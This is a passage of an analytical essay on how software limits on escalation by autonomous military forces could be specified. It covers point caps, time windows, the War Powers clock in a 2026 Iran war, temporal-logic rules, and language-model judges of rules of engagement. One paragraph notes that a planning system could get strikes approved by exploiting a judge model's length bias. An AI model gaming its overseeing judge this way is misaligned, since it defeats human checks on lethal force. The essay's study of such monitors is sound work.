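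Douglass and colleagues think their results best fit the bargaining theory of war. In that theory, fighting shows both sides who would probably win, so they can settle, whereas a new alliance makes the outcome harder to predict. They found little support for either classic theory, that threats deter or that threats provoke. The results also conflict with both main scales on attacks, which have the most hostile value on Goldstein's scale and the second-highest score in Rivera's scheme but were a mild sign in this study that a crisis was ending. The ratings from Goldstein's panel fit the results better for lesser acts, since mobilisation went with longer crises and expressions of disapproval with shorter ones.

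#### Whether an act has a stable effect

An act's effect depended on how long ago it had happened. Most behaviours mattered less over time, and the effects of a few reversed. At first, a statement that the crisis was over predicted a quick end, but if events continued long enough afterwards, it predicted a longer crisis, presumably because only some of the participants had stopped.

Combinations of acts also affected the prediction. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, a rejection soon after a mobilisation lowered the predicted length, although mobilisation usually raised it. Later, the Soviet shooting-down of an American U-2 spy plane raised the predicted length, although attacks usually lowered it. Douglass and colleagues mention the run of crises before the First World War as an example of similar moves sometimes leading to calm and sometimes not. A fixed points table gives each act one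 value, so it would have been wrong in at least some of these cases.

Even the averages need careful interpretation, because the study is observational and its findings are correlations. For example, mediators may arrive when both sides are already tired, so mediation may be a sign that a crisis is ending rather than the cause. Each step is a sentence in a historian's account rather than a unit of time, so a month-long siege covered in one sentence counts as a single step. The paper also contradicts itself about outside states joining a war. Its results list this among the signs of a longer crisis, but its discussion lists it among events that may bring a quick end.

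The larger problem for a software limit is how the study defines de-escalation. A crisis can end quickly because one side has crushed the other, so a nuclear strike that forced a surrender would count as de-escalation. The researchers also note that decisive violence may be followed years later by a new crisis between the same states, which the study would record separately. Their measure was meant to describe how crises develop, and it does that reasonably well. But if a programmer copied its values into clause 4, an attack would score negative points, and each strike would increase the number of further strikes the force could make before reaching its cap.

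## Time windows, resets and shifting baselines

Clause 4 of the example policy allows 10 points in 24 hours but doesn't specify which 24 hours. A programmer could read it in at least three ways. With the same cap and points table, one reading permits a pair of strikes that the other two would block.

### Three ways of counting

Let *p* be the points for a past action and *a* its age in hours when the force proposes a new one. Under every method, the software totals the past points that still count, adds the points for the new action, and holds the action if the result is above 10. The methods differ in which past points count:

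- *Calendar window:* *p* for every action since midnight.
- *Sliding window:* *p* for every action with *a* < 24.
- *Exponential decay:* *p* × 2^(−*a*/*h*) for every past action, where *h* is the half-life, the time in which an action loses half its weight.

Suppose a force carries out a 9-point action at hour 23, counting from midnight, and proposes another at hour 25. The half-life is 12 hours.

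| Method | Past points at hour 25 | Total with the new action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar window | 0 | 9 | Allow |
| Sliding window | 9 | 18 | Hold until hour 47 |
| Exponential decay | 8.0 | 17.0 | Hold until hour 61 |

Under decay, the software allows the second action only when the first action's score has fallen to 1 point. That takes 12 × log₂ 9, or about 38 hours.

The calendar window is the weakest of the three, because a force can use 10 points just before midnight and 10 more just after it. The result also depends on the time zone. Actions at hours 23 and 25 in London time fall on different days in London but on the same day in Moscow, which is three hours ahead in winter, so software using Moscow time would hold the second. The policy therefore has to name a time zone, or two programs could give different results.

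A 24-hour sliding window has no fixed reset time, but a force can still stay under the limit by spacing out its actions. If it carries out a 9-point action every 25 hours, each one drops out of the window an hour before the next, so the software allows them indefinitely. Over 30 days, the force can carry out 29 actions worth 261 points in total, and its score never goes above 9. This can happen unintentionally, for example if a daily raid starts an hour later each day.

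The decaying score catches this pattern, because after 25 hours the first action still counts for 2.1 points and the second would bring the total to 11.1. But it allows a 9-point action every 40 hours indefinitely. It also allows more small actions than the sliding window, about 13 evenly spaced 1-point actions a day instead of 10. A half-life of about 16.6 hours would roughly remove that difference, but it would lengthen the wait after a 9-point action to about 53 hours.

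A second cap over a longer period is a simpler remedy. If the policy also allowed no more than 40 points in 30 days, the software would hold the fifth of the actions spaced 25 hours apart, just over four days after the first. Payne's simulation similarly combined a five-turn memory with a slower-fading memory for the worst surprises.

There is little evidence for choosing any of these numbers. Douglass and colleagues found fading effects, which support some kind of decay, but they counted sentences rather than hours, so their results can't be used to set a half-life.

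### Resets

All three methods reset the count by time alone. A policy could also let an event or a person reset it.

Suppose a human approves the held action at hour 25. If the approved action counts towards the decaying score, the score rises to 17, and for the next 11 hours the software holds even a 1-point action. If it doesn't count, the score stays at 8 although the force has just carried out a second 9-point action against the adversary. A third option is to reset the score to zero after each approval, but then one approval permits the action and another 10 points after it. Counting the action is inconvenient, but it is the only option that keeps the score consistent with what the force has done.

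Some systems stop at one level and resume only at a lower one, as a thermostat does to avoid switching a boiler on and off every minute. A force could stop when its score reaches 10 points and resume only when the score has fallen to 4. With a 12-hour half-life, that takes about 16 hours. The pause gives both governments time to talk, which they would not have if the force could resume as soon as its score dropped just below 10. The lower level has no effect on a force that spaces out its actions so that its score never reaches 10.

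Whether a timer should end the pause depends on what caused it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which is about AI systems that escape human control, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends responding to accidents with automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against an intelligent adversary, he would keep the measures in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them early restores the earlier situation. By the same reasoning, a timer suits two automated forces that have been provoking each other by mistake, since breaking the loop may be enough, but it is a poor choice when one side is deliberately waiting for it to run out.

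Resetting every record at a ceasefire would loosen one clause and tighten another. Clearing the points log loosens clause 4, because the force gets its 10 points back. Clearing the set of target classes already struck tightens clause 2, because the next strike on each class counts as new again. A cautious force would clear the set and keep the points log. It would also need a test for whether there is a ceasefire, and governments have disagreed about that even when the facts were public.

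### The 60-day clock

The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 caps time instead of points. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026) notes that the period can be extended to 90 days only for a safe withdrawal.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CBS News, President Trump's notification of 2 March started the 60-day clock, so the deadline was 1 May. Counting from the attack would have made it 29 April. On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April and there had been no exchange of fire since. Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth,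 had suggested that the clock can "pause or stop" during a ceasefire.

Fighting resumed on 7 July. In The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026), Reuters describes a letter dated 10 July that the administration saw as opening a new 60-day period. The deadline depends on what one thinks the ceasefire did:

| Effect of the April ceasefire | Days counted by 10 July | Deadline |
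|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 1 May |
| It paused the count until 7 July | 39 | 31 July |
| It ended the count, and the July letter started a new one | 0 | 8 September |

A program could calculate any of these dates, but people dispute which row applies because that depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the law doesn't define. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* sets out two readings. In 1975 the State Department defined hostilities as American units actively exchanging fire with opposing forces. A House committee report on the original bill had described the term more broadly, to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired". The American blockade of Iranian ports, which continued after 7 April, easily fits the committee's description.

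The question "Has there been an exchange of fire since 7 April?" is close to machine-checkable, yet even here the answer in the letter of 1 May looks wrong. According to Just Security, an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian vessel on 19 April. On 4 May, US forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. An expert quoted by Brookings also found it implausible that a partial ceasefire had stopped the clock.

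In September 2025 the administration reported under the same law its first strike on an alleged drug boat. In November an official also argued that the continuing strikes did not amount to hostilities, because mostly uncrewed aircraft carried them out from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. If that argument is right, a force made up only of drones might never start the clock, however many people it killed.

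The law has also had little practical effect on the war, which was still going on in November, after every deadline in the table had passed. IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that both houses passed a resolution in June directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities, and that senators of both parties questioned the restarted deadline in July. According to the Straits Times' *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*, the administration ignored the resolution and legal experts disagreed on whether it was binding. On 19 November the Senate rejected another resolution by 51 votes to 48 (Republic World, *US Senate Republicans Block Iran War Powers Resolution*). Software could at least stop at its deadline without waiting for a vote, but an official who could restart the count by typing "ceasefire" into the log would control the limit.

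### Separate incidents or one campaign

Presidents have restarted the clock without a ceasefire by treating each exchange of fire as a separate event. During the Tanker War of 1987–88, American and Iranian forces fought repeatedly in the Persian Gulf over at least ten months. The Reagan administration sent Congress several reports, some of which said it considered the matter closed. The Obama administration reported its strikes on the Islamic State almost weekly in August and September 2014, then argued instead that a 2001 authorisation covered them. The Biden administration reported strikes on Iran-backed militias one set at a time between October 2023 and January 2024. Just Security calls this "salami-slicing", though it accepts that the first reports in 2014 were a good-faith effort to describe distinct operations.

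The United States argued the reverse about the Tanker War when Iran sued it at the International Court of Justice for destroying Iranian oil platforms. US lawyers said the Court should judge the proportionality of the US response against a "recurring pattern of attacks", not only the most recent one. The government benefited from both positions, because treating the incidents as separate in Washington kept the 60-day clock from running out, and treating them as connected at the Court justified a larger response.

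Lawyers call the second approach the "accumulation of events" doctrine. It holds that several small attacks may together be grave enough to meet the legal test for an armed attack. The Court's wording allows for the doctrine, but the Court has not relied on it. In *Nicaragua* it was unsure whether the cross-border raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms* (2003) it concluded that the incidents the United States complained of did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States, "even taken cumulatively".

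Neither judgment specifies a period over which attacks add up or how many are enough, so a programmer can't take a time window from the doctrine. But the doctrine does show why a 24-hour window is too short. If a victim may lawfully count ten months of small strikes together, a log that drops each strike after a day won't reliably indicate when the victim will consider itself attacked.

### Windows in conflict data

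Researchers who count conflicts also have to decide which incidents belong together. *Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1816–1992* (Jones, Bremer and Singer, 1996) describes a dispute as a single historical case made up of incidents that range from threats to combat short of war. In the Correlates of War data, which include these disputes, incidents must occur within six months of each other to belong to the same dispute.

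This six-month rule measures the time since the last incident, not the number of incidents in a fixed period. Ten incidents at five-month intervals can form one dispute lasting nearly four years, while the same ten at seven-month intervals would be ten disputes. An advantage for a software limit is that a force can't reset the count by pausing for a day or two. Applied to Iran, the rule would have treated the fighting before April and after July as a single conflict, because the lull lasted only three months even by the administration's account.

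Researchers still disagree about where disputes begin and end, despite having a written rule. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little recommend dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, for not meeting the project's own criteria. Some had no codable incident, and others should have been part of another dispute because the issue, period and actors overlapped. The six-month rule covers only timing, so someone still has to decide whether two incidents belong to the same dispute. Timing can be uncertain too, because researchers relying on old newspapers can often date an incident only to the month. A force knows exactly when it fired, so uncertain dates are a problem only if the policy also counts the enemy's actions.

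Sweden's Uppsala Conflict Data Program records an armed conflict between organised parties, at least one of them a state, if fighting between them causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict that causes only 20 deaths in December and 20 in January therefore falls short in both years, while one that causes 25 in a single week of March qualifies. This matters little for a yearbook, because few conflicts fall right at the threshold and combatants don't plan wars to avoid being recorded. It matters more for a cap on military actions, because a force that operates under the cap every day has a reason to learn where the threshold is.

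### Whether the adversary's memory resets

An adversary keeps its own records of a force's actions, and the force's software can't clear them. Patell and Guest, writing on how a powerful state could reassure its rivals, note that a track record of restraint may make adversaries more willing to believe its commitments. A bad record presumably makes them less willing, and a state can't build either in 24 hours. Patell and Guest also point out that a state's aims can change with its leaders. An adversary might therefore discount years of good behaviour after an election, or stop holding a previous government's record against a new one, and the force's log wouldn't show either change.

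The Iran war suggests how long such memories can be. According to Just Security, the Trump administration argued that hostilities had ended in April while also arguing that the two countries had been in hostilities since 1979. In his letter of 10 July, which started the new count, Trump went over the April ceasefire and a June memorandum that he accused Iran of violating. If Iran's leaders remember American actions in the same way, they saw the strikes of 7 July as a continuation of the war, regardless of the count in Washington.

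A programmer could partly allow for this by giving more serious acts a longer half-life. A raid on a radar station might fade from the score over months, and a strike on a truck over hours. But somebody would have to choose a half-life for every type of action, and no study of escalation scores provides these values.

### Shifting baselines

Some limits compare an action with recent practice instead of adding up points. The baseline is the level of violence that the parties already accept as normal, and the software holds any action that goes too far above it. The designer has to decide whether the baseline changes over time.

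Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes in one week and 5% more each week after that. One version of the software sets the weekly limit 20% above the average of the previous four weeks. The other keeps the baseline at 100, so the limit stays at 120. When the software holds a strike, a human approves it and it goes ahead.

| Week | Strikes | Limit with a moving baseline | Held | Limit with a frozen baseline | Held |
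|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 122 | 129 | 0 | 120 | 2 |
| 26 | 356 | 378 | 0 | 120 | 236 |
| 52 | 1,264 | 1,345 | 0 | 120 | 1,144 |

After a year, the force is striking more than twelve times as often. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew in much the same way. Over the year, the moving baseline holds no strikes. The frozen baseline detects the increase in the fourth week, but by the end of the year it is holding nine in ten strikes. A limit that strict is close to a ban, and commanders would probably switch it off.

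The baseline that matters is the adversary's, and some evidence suggests that it moves. If Russia held back over Ukraine because each new Western weapon had months to become normal, it was judging each one against something like a moving average. Washington's baseline also seems to have moved in the spring of 2026. On 7 May, American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An official told Axios, in *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026), that the United States saw the operation as neither restarting the war nor breaking the ceasefire. On the first day of most ceasefires, air strikes on a port would surely have counted as a breach, but after a month of blockade and intermittent fire, an official could describe them as compatible with one.

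A moving baseline works well after a lull. Four weeks without a strike bring the average down to zero, so the software holds the next strike even if it would once have been routine. The 60-day clock, as the administration read it, instead gave the president a full new 60 days after the quiet period.

The software could also use both baselines, holding a strike if the week's total exceeds the recent average by 20% or reaches twice the level at the last human review. In the example, the second condition would trigger in weeks 15, 30 and 45. Three reviews a year is manageable, and at each one somebody would have to look at the whole climb since the previous review and decide whether to accept it as the new normal. The doubling threshold is as arbitrary as the 20% one, and a force whose weekly total rose gradually by 90% and then levelled off would never trigger a review.

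## Who or what applies the definition

A clause can give exact distances and dates and still depend on a word such as "hostile", which someone or something has to apply to a particular vehicle. A force could use formal logic, people trained to sort events into categories, or a language model to do this. Formal logic is consistent, but it needs facts from elsewhere. People and language models can supply those facts, but they make mistakes, and even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones when almost every action they check is harmless.

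### Clause 3 in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. Engineers use it to specify what software must always or never do. A program called a model checker then searches the states that a mathematical model of the software can reach, and either confirms the statement or finds a sequence of events that violates it.

Clause 3 of the example policy holds any strike within 50 km of a listed nuclear site until a human approves it. For a single strike, a first attempt in temporal logic is:

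□ ( near → ( ¬fire U approve ) )

- *near* is true when the force has proposed the strike and its aim point is less than 50 km from a listed site.
- *fire* is true when the weapon fires.
- *approve* is true from the moment a human approves the strike.
- □ means "always": whatever follows it holds at every moment.
- → means "if … then".
- ¬ means "not".
- U means "until".

So at every moment, if the strike is near a listed site, the weapon does not fire until a human approves.

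This looks right but contains a mistake. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the approval to arrive eventually, so the formula is false whenever a human refuses a strike. A model checker would find that case. The repair is to add "or the weapon never fires", using ∨ for "or":

□ ( near → ( ( ¬fire U approve ) ∨ □ ¬fire ) )

A model checker would not find every mistake. If the programmer uses one *approve* variable for the whole force instead of one per strike, an approval on Monday releases a different strike on Tuesday, and the formula is still true.

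Some versions of the logic include time limits. With ◇ for "eventually", the formula □ ( refer → ◇[0,600] answer ) requires an answer to every referral within 600 seconds. Software can't make an officer answer, so an engineer could prove that the requirement is met only by assuming that the officer answers in time. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes the common practice of stating such assumptions about the environment in the specification.

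A rule might allow the force to fire only on hostile targets, □ ( fire → hostile ). A model checker can prove that the software never fires unless the variable *hostile* is true. But the variable gets its value from outside the proof, perhaps from an image classifier or an operator. If the classifier labels a fishing boat as hostile, the software can fire on the boat without violating the rule. The proof doesn't depend on what *hostile* means, so it would be just as valid if the variable had another name. *Near* also gets its value from outside the proof, but any programmer can implement its definition, which consists of a distance and a list.

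### What resisted in air and road rules

Engineers have had the same difficulty with civil regulations. Sogokon and colleagues review an attempt by Webster and colleagues to check a model of an uncrewed aircraft's control system against Britain's Rules of the Air. The rules are about 15,000 words long, and Webster's team formalised three passages. One requires two aircraft to turn right if they are approaching head-on and there is a danger of collision. The others cover turns near an aerodrome and taxiing without permission. A programmer can replace "danger of collision" with a minimum distance. However, Sogokon and colleagues found no current way to formalise requirements that refer to a pilot of a certain skill, and they consider it impractical to formalise the whole document.

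Traffic rules are hard to formalize when they require care for others. A German rule forbids a driver who changes lanes to overtake from endangering anyone following behind. Researchers who put the rule into a theorem prover had to decide for themselves what "endangered" meant. Engineers at the company Mobileye did the same for "reasonable care", partly by defining a minimum safe distance between vehicles. Critics object that Mobileye's rules are meant to keep the car from being blamed for accidents, which is not the same as preventing them. A limit on escalation could fail in the same way if a force complied with every clause and still ended up in a war that it could plausibly blame on the adversary.

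The most complete attempt on this subject is *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022). They analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. A car sends the program a list of its beliefs and intentions, and the program returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should".

Rule 226 of the Code requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", generally when the driver can't see for more than 100 metres. The Prolog version leaves out the 100 metres and only checks whether the car's list of beliefs includes "visibilitySeriouslyReduced", so whoever builds the car has to decide how it recognises fog. The legal duty to be considerate is vaguer still. The program returns it as something the car must do, but Collenette and colleagues treat defining it as outside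 the scope of their work.

A rule in this system applies only if the car reports that all its conditions are met, so a car that fails to detect fog is not told to turn on its headlights. If a limit on escalation worked the same way, it would allow a strike whenever the data needed to stop it were missing. It would be safer to hold back every strike unless the data show that it is allowed.

Collenette and colleagues also simulated a car that obeyed only the "must" rules. After overtaking, it stayed in the overtaking lane, and it turned right in front of oncoming traffic. It was driving legally, but they would have failed it on a driving test. A car that also followed the "should" rules would have passed. This suggests that a long list of specific advice can partly stand in for an undefined word like "considerate".

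### Ten rules for guarding a checkpoint

Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, contain more of these words than traffic rules do. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) wrote ten such rules for drones, ground vehicles and robots guarding a simulated checkpoint with four gates.

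| Rule, in brief | What a sensor or record can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent | Nothing | Hostile intent |
| 2. Identify unknown vehicles and people before escalation | Whether a number plate or pass is on a list | What counts as escalation |
| 3. Attempt de-escalation before containment or force | The order of events, once someone lists the acts that count | – |
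| 4. Keep a standoff distance until identity and intent are clear | The distance, once someone sets it | Intent |
| 5. Operators cannot override safety constraints or these rules | Which instruction ranks higher | – |
| 6. No pursuit outside the perimeter without authorisation | Position, and a record of the authorisation | – |
| 7. Stay out of restricted zones unless there is a verified threat | Position | Whether there is a threat |
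| 8. Only observe and report if noncombatants may be present | Nothing | Who is a noncombatant |
| 9. Current sensor data must justify potentially harmful actions | The age of the data | Whether the data justify the action |
| 10. If intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring | Nothing | Whether intent is ambiguous |

Software can apply rules 3, 5 and 6 after a little drafting. The other seven depend on judgement, although four of them also include something measurable. Rule 1 refers to sensor evidence, but it depends on intent, which no sensor detects. A camera can show a truck accelerating towards a gate, but not whether the driver is attacking or has lost his brakes. Rule 2 uses the term "escalation" without defining it, so a programmer would need a definition before coding the rule.

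Rule 10 is useful because it specifies what to do when the answer is unknown. It works only if the system detects that the answer is unknown, so a classifier that mislabels a truck with high confidence will never trigger it.

### Rules of engagement as legal code

A proposal from November 2026 would turn such rules into code with legal force. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, suggest that a defence force enter each autonomous system in a register, with the name of an officer who is accountable for it. A planner then writes the mission plan in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with deterministic rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock checks the act against the rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate". ("Escalate" here has its office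 meaning, to refer a decision to a superior.)

The worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A chip on the drone applies four clauses before each manoeuvre, even if the radio link is down. When the link returns, a control system on the ground checks the drone's records against two more clauses. If the drone reaches the limits in the plan while out of contact, it loses its authority to continue.

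The design suits rules about places and times. It doesn't solve the problem of defining "hostile", because the planner still has to give the deterministic rule a condition that software can evaluate. It would improve the record, though. The system logs each verdict with the version of the rules in force, so an inquiry could find out who had chosen a 50 km radius and when.

Officers still do much of the work. A legal officer reviews the coded rules, the officer who approves the plan is recorded as having set its scope, and the accountable officer chooses how closely humans supervise the system. For designated classes of engagement, a force can also require several named officers' interlocks to each return "allow". This is a weaker check than it appears because an interlock is software. Its "allow" may mean only that the act fits rules the officer approved earlier, and the officer may never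 have looked at the case. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation as an open question.

### How often trained readers agree

If people apply the definition, it matters whether two of them would judge the same case the same way. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the most detailed figures on this agreement. ICBe (International Crisis Behavior Events) is the dataset used in the study of 475 crises that tried to learn point values from history. For each event in a sentence, coders recorded who was involved, whether armed means were used, whether aggression rose or fell, and which specific acts took place. Two experts and two novices typically coded each crisis.

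Agreement in the table is the share of other coders who gave the same sentence the same label.

| Group or type of question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Novices | 31% |
| Experts | 65% |
| After dropping labels with too little support | 73% |
| Broad questions with few options | 75–80% |
| Fine distinctions between specific acts | 50–60% |

The experts had an advantage over most officers because they had helped to write the coding scheme. Even so, their agreement fell to 20% in some parts of it, according to *ICBeLLM* (2024). Novices reached at most 40% agreement in any part, and in some they did not agree at all.

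Coders agreed least on the finest distinctions. This is a problem for a drone force, because its software can already detect that a strike is armed and the force needs help with the finer categories. Agreement on broad questions is also weaker than it looks. If a question has two equally common answers, coders who guess will agree half the time, so 80% agreement is only 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

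Coders reported low confidence in 20% of sentences. In a little under half of those, no category in the scheme fitted the event, and in most of the rest the coders needed more knowledge. Some disagreements came from personal habit, since some coders applied many labels and others chose the single best one. Others came from wording, because a general might mean the same thing by "We will bomb you unless you withdraw" and "we will not bomb you if you withdraw", but the first is a threat and the second can be read as a promise. A scale such as Goldstein's would score the first as hostile and the second as friendly.

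Training helps people apply a definition consistently. For *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of news events, three coders practised on seven reports per round. Their agreement was fairly low in the first round and high after the third, partly because they knew the region and its culture. A force could train its reviewing officers in the same way, though it would have to repeat the training as officers moved to other posts. The training would also teach the officers to agree with each other, but not necessarily with the adversary, who would not have received it.

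ICBe's coders had an easier task than those officers would, because they worked from crisis accounts that a small group of scholars had written in a consistent style after the events. An officer has to judge a strike from sensor data before it happens. Even the scheme's basic division of acts into "escalatory" and "de-escalatory" was provisional, and Douglass and colleagues called it "perhaps premature" in their study of the 475 crises.

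### Language models as coders and judges

Before language models, most large event datasets used programs that matched words in news reports against a dictionary. Such programs are consistent but can be badly wrong. Douglass and colleagues point out in presenting ICBe that one widely used dataset, ICEWS, contains 263 events of the type "Detonate Nuclear Weapons" between 1995 and 2019. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in those years, and nuclear tests would account for only a small fraction of the total. The nuclear threshold is the easiest line to check from a force's own munitions data, but a program that relies on news reports can still get it wrong.

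Language models do much better. *ICBeLLM* tested an open model on consumer hardware, which recovered about 72% of the codings on which ICBe's human readers had agreed. That is roughly how often one expert agrees with another, and far more often than a novice does. However, the test left out the codings on which humans disagreed, which are the cases where a force would most want a second opinion. The figure dates from early 2024, and newer models may well score higher.

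In the checkpoint study, one language model writes a plan and a "JudgeLLM" checks it against the rules before any action is taken. Solanki and colleagues tested four small open models on ten commands, such as moving a drone or responding to an unknown vehicle. Their lenient count of successes accepted the judge's overall verdict, while their strict count required compliance with every rule. Gemma-2B scored 100% on both. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80% on the lenient count and 70% on the strict one, a difference of one command.

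Ten commands are too few to rank the models, and results from small models that run without a graphics card are weak evidence about the best current ones. The design still offers more general lessons. One command, "send all assets to the east gate immediately", broke a rule that every gate must have at least one guard. Solanki and colleagues note that the lenient count could still accept such a plan if the judge thought it met the overall aim of monitoring the gates. A short program that counted the guards at each gate would have caught the violation every time. A force should therefore not use a language model to check any rule that ordinary code can check.

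The judge may also not be given the right rule. The system has 30 rules, including the ten rules of engagement above, and it gives the judge the three whose wording is most similar to the command. "Follow that car past the fence" shares only the word "the" with the rule against pursuing people outside the perimeter. The judge is the same model as the planner with a different prompt, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. None of the ten commands explicitly called for force, so the study barely tested the rule on hostile intent.

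Solanki and colleagues cite research in which strong models judged chatbot answers and agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, but were biased by the answers' order and length. If the length bias carried over to judging military actions, a planning system could make a strike more likely to be approved by writing a longer justification.

A language model's verdict also isn't strictly machine-checkable, since the four models in the checkpoint study gave different results on the same commands. Even a single model can change its answer when asked again, as models often did when choosing actions in the nuclear benchmark of August 2026. A policy could name one exact model with fixed settings so that all of the force's drones would agree, but they would then all make the same mistakes.

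### Ten escalatory actions among 10,000

Suppose a force's drones propose 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which the adversary would regard as escalatory. Suppose also that a judge, human or machine, correctly classifies 95% of the escalatory actions and 95% of the others. It would catch 9 or 10 of the escalatory actions, but it would also wrongly stop about 500 of the other 9,990.

Only about one in 54 held actions is then escalatory. If a human spends five minutes on each held action, the reviews take more than 42 hours a day. An officer who has just approved fifty non-escalatory strikes in a row may not check the next one carefully. The judge also misses an escalatory action about every two days.

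A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. Software that never held anything would classify 99.9% of the day's actions correctly, so a buyer should ask for a separate error rate for each kind of action.

A force could combine several checks to reduce the number of false alarms:

| Arrangement | Escalatory actions caught, of 10 | Ordinary actions held, of 9,990 | Share of held actions that are escalatory |
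|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| Two judges, hold if either objects | 10.0 | 974 | 1% |
| Two judges, hold only if both object | 9.0 | 25 | 27% |
| A simple test passes 500 actions to one judge, including all 10 | 9.5 | 25 | 28% |

The figures for two judges assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Two copies of the same model make related mistakes, and two officers from the same staff college may too. The last arrangement works only if the simple test misses none of the 10. Clauses 1 to 3 of the example policy would probably have missed NATO's Tomahawk strike in 1995, so a judge who reviewed only what those clauses flagged would never have seen it.

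It is also unclear how a researcher could show that a judge is right 95% of the time. That would require a large set of past actions with correct labels, and ICBe's experts agreed on only 65% of theirs. A judge that matched one expert perfectly could still often disagree with another. The adversary's reactions would make better labels, but wars produce few clear ones, and governments often conceal what they thought at the time.

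## Whether escalation lies in the act or in the adversary's reading of it

Labelling past actions by the adversary's reactions assumes that the adversary decides what counts as escalation. Theorists disagree about this. Some think certain acts are escalatory however the adversary interprets them, while others think that whether an act is escalatory depends only on what the adversary infers from it. A third group treats escalation as a relation between an act, its context and a convention that both sides know. The first view is the easiest to program, because software can examine a planned act but cannot read an adversary's thoughts.

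### Lines that everyone can see

The simplest argument that escalation lies in the act is that some acts have very large effects. A strike that kills 50,000 people in a capital city will alarm any government, and software could flag it from a casualty forecast.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars in a similar way. They often can't negotiate openly, so they settle on limits that stand out to both, such as a river, a border or a complete absence of poison gas. Using no gas works better as a limit than using a little, because neither side has to guess how much counts as a little.

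Each side also has to know that the other sees the line, and that the other knows this too. The opponent can then learn something from a crossing even if it does little damage. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted in Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), describes thresholds as lines that "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity".

The bombing of Japan in 1945 shows that an attack's salience does not depend only on its size. According to RAND's 2008 study, the first firebombing of Tokyo caused far more death and damage than any later air attack, including the one on Hiroshima. Yet American and Japanese leaders both saw the atomic bomb as the start of a new phase of the war. No convention about atomic bombs existed yet, so the weapon itself must have seemed different to them. A test based on casualties would have rated the Tokyo raid as the greater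 escalation.

Even the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can be unclear, though. The RAND team notes that Cold War analysts worried that an adversary might mistake a fuel-air explosive, a very powerful conventional bomb, for a small nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion in space that damaged only satellites or electronics might not clearly seem to cross the line. In both cases, a warhead check would identify the weapon correctly but could still predict the adversary's reaction poorly. Schelling himself thought that small nuclear weapons differed from large conventional ones mainly because of a tradition that they were different. If so, the line is clear to those who share that tradition, but not necessarily to everyone.

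### What the adversary infers

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information into what they already believe. A government that considers its rival aggressive will probably interpret an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for an attack, while one that thinks its rival is frightened may see the same movement as defensive.

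Jervis compared two models of how threats work. In the deterrence model, an aggressor sees concessions as a sign of weakness, so firmness prevents war. In the spiral model, each state is mainly afraid of the other, so firmness confirms those fears and makes war more likely. A naval deployment could therefore deter one adversary and provoke another. Software can't determine which model applies from the ships' positions alone.

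He also described some common errors. Leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, and they assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. Both errors make accidents more dangerous. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner that the system had misidentified as a fighter, killing 290 people. The American government insisted that it was an accident. According to The Forge, Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate aggression, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. (Payne built a similar gap into his simulation's accidents, after which the opponent "sees only the action, not the intent", a line quoted in the LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.)

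If escalation lies entirely in the adversary's reading, a drone that crosses a border and returns undetected has not escalated anything, while an attack that never happened can still lead to war. Russia's missile strike of January 2026, which it called a response to a drone attack that Ukraine denied, may be a mild example of the second case. But an adversary's inferences usually have some connection to what the other side did, since deterrence would otherwise be impossible.

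### Act, context and convention

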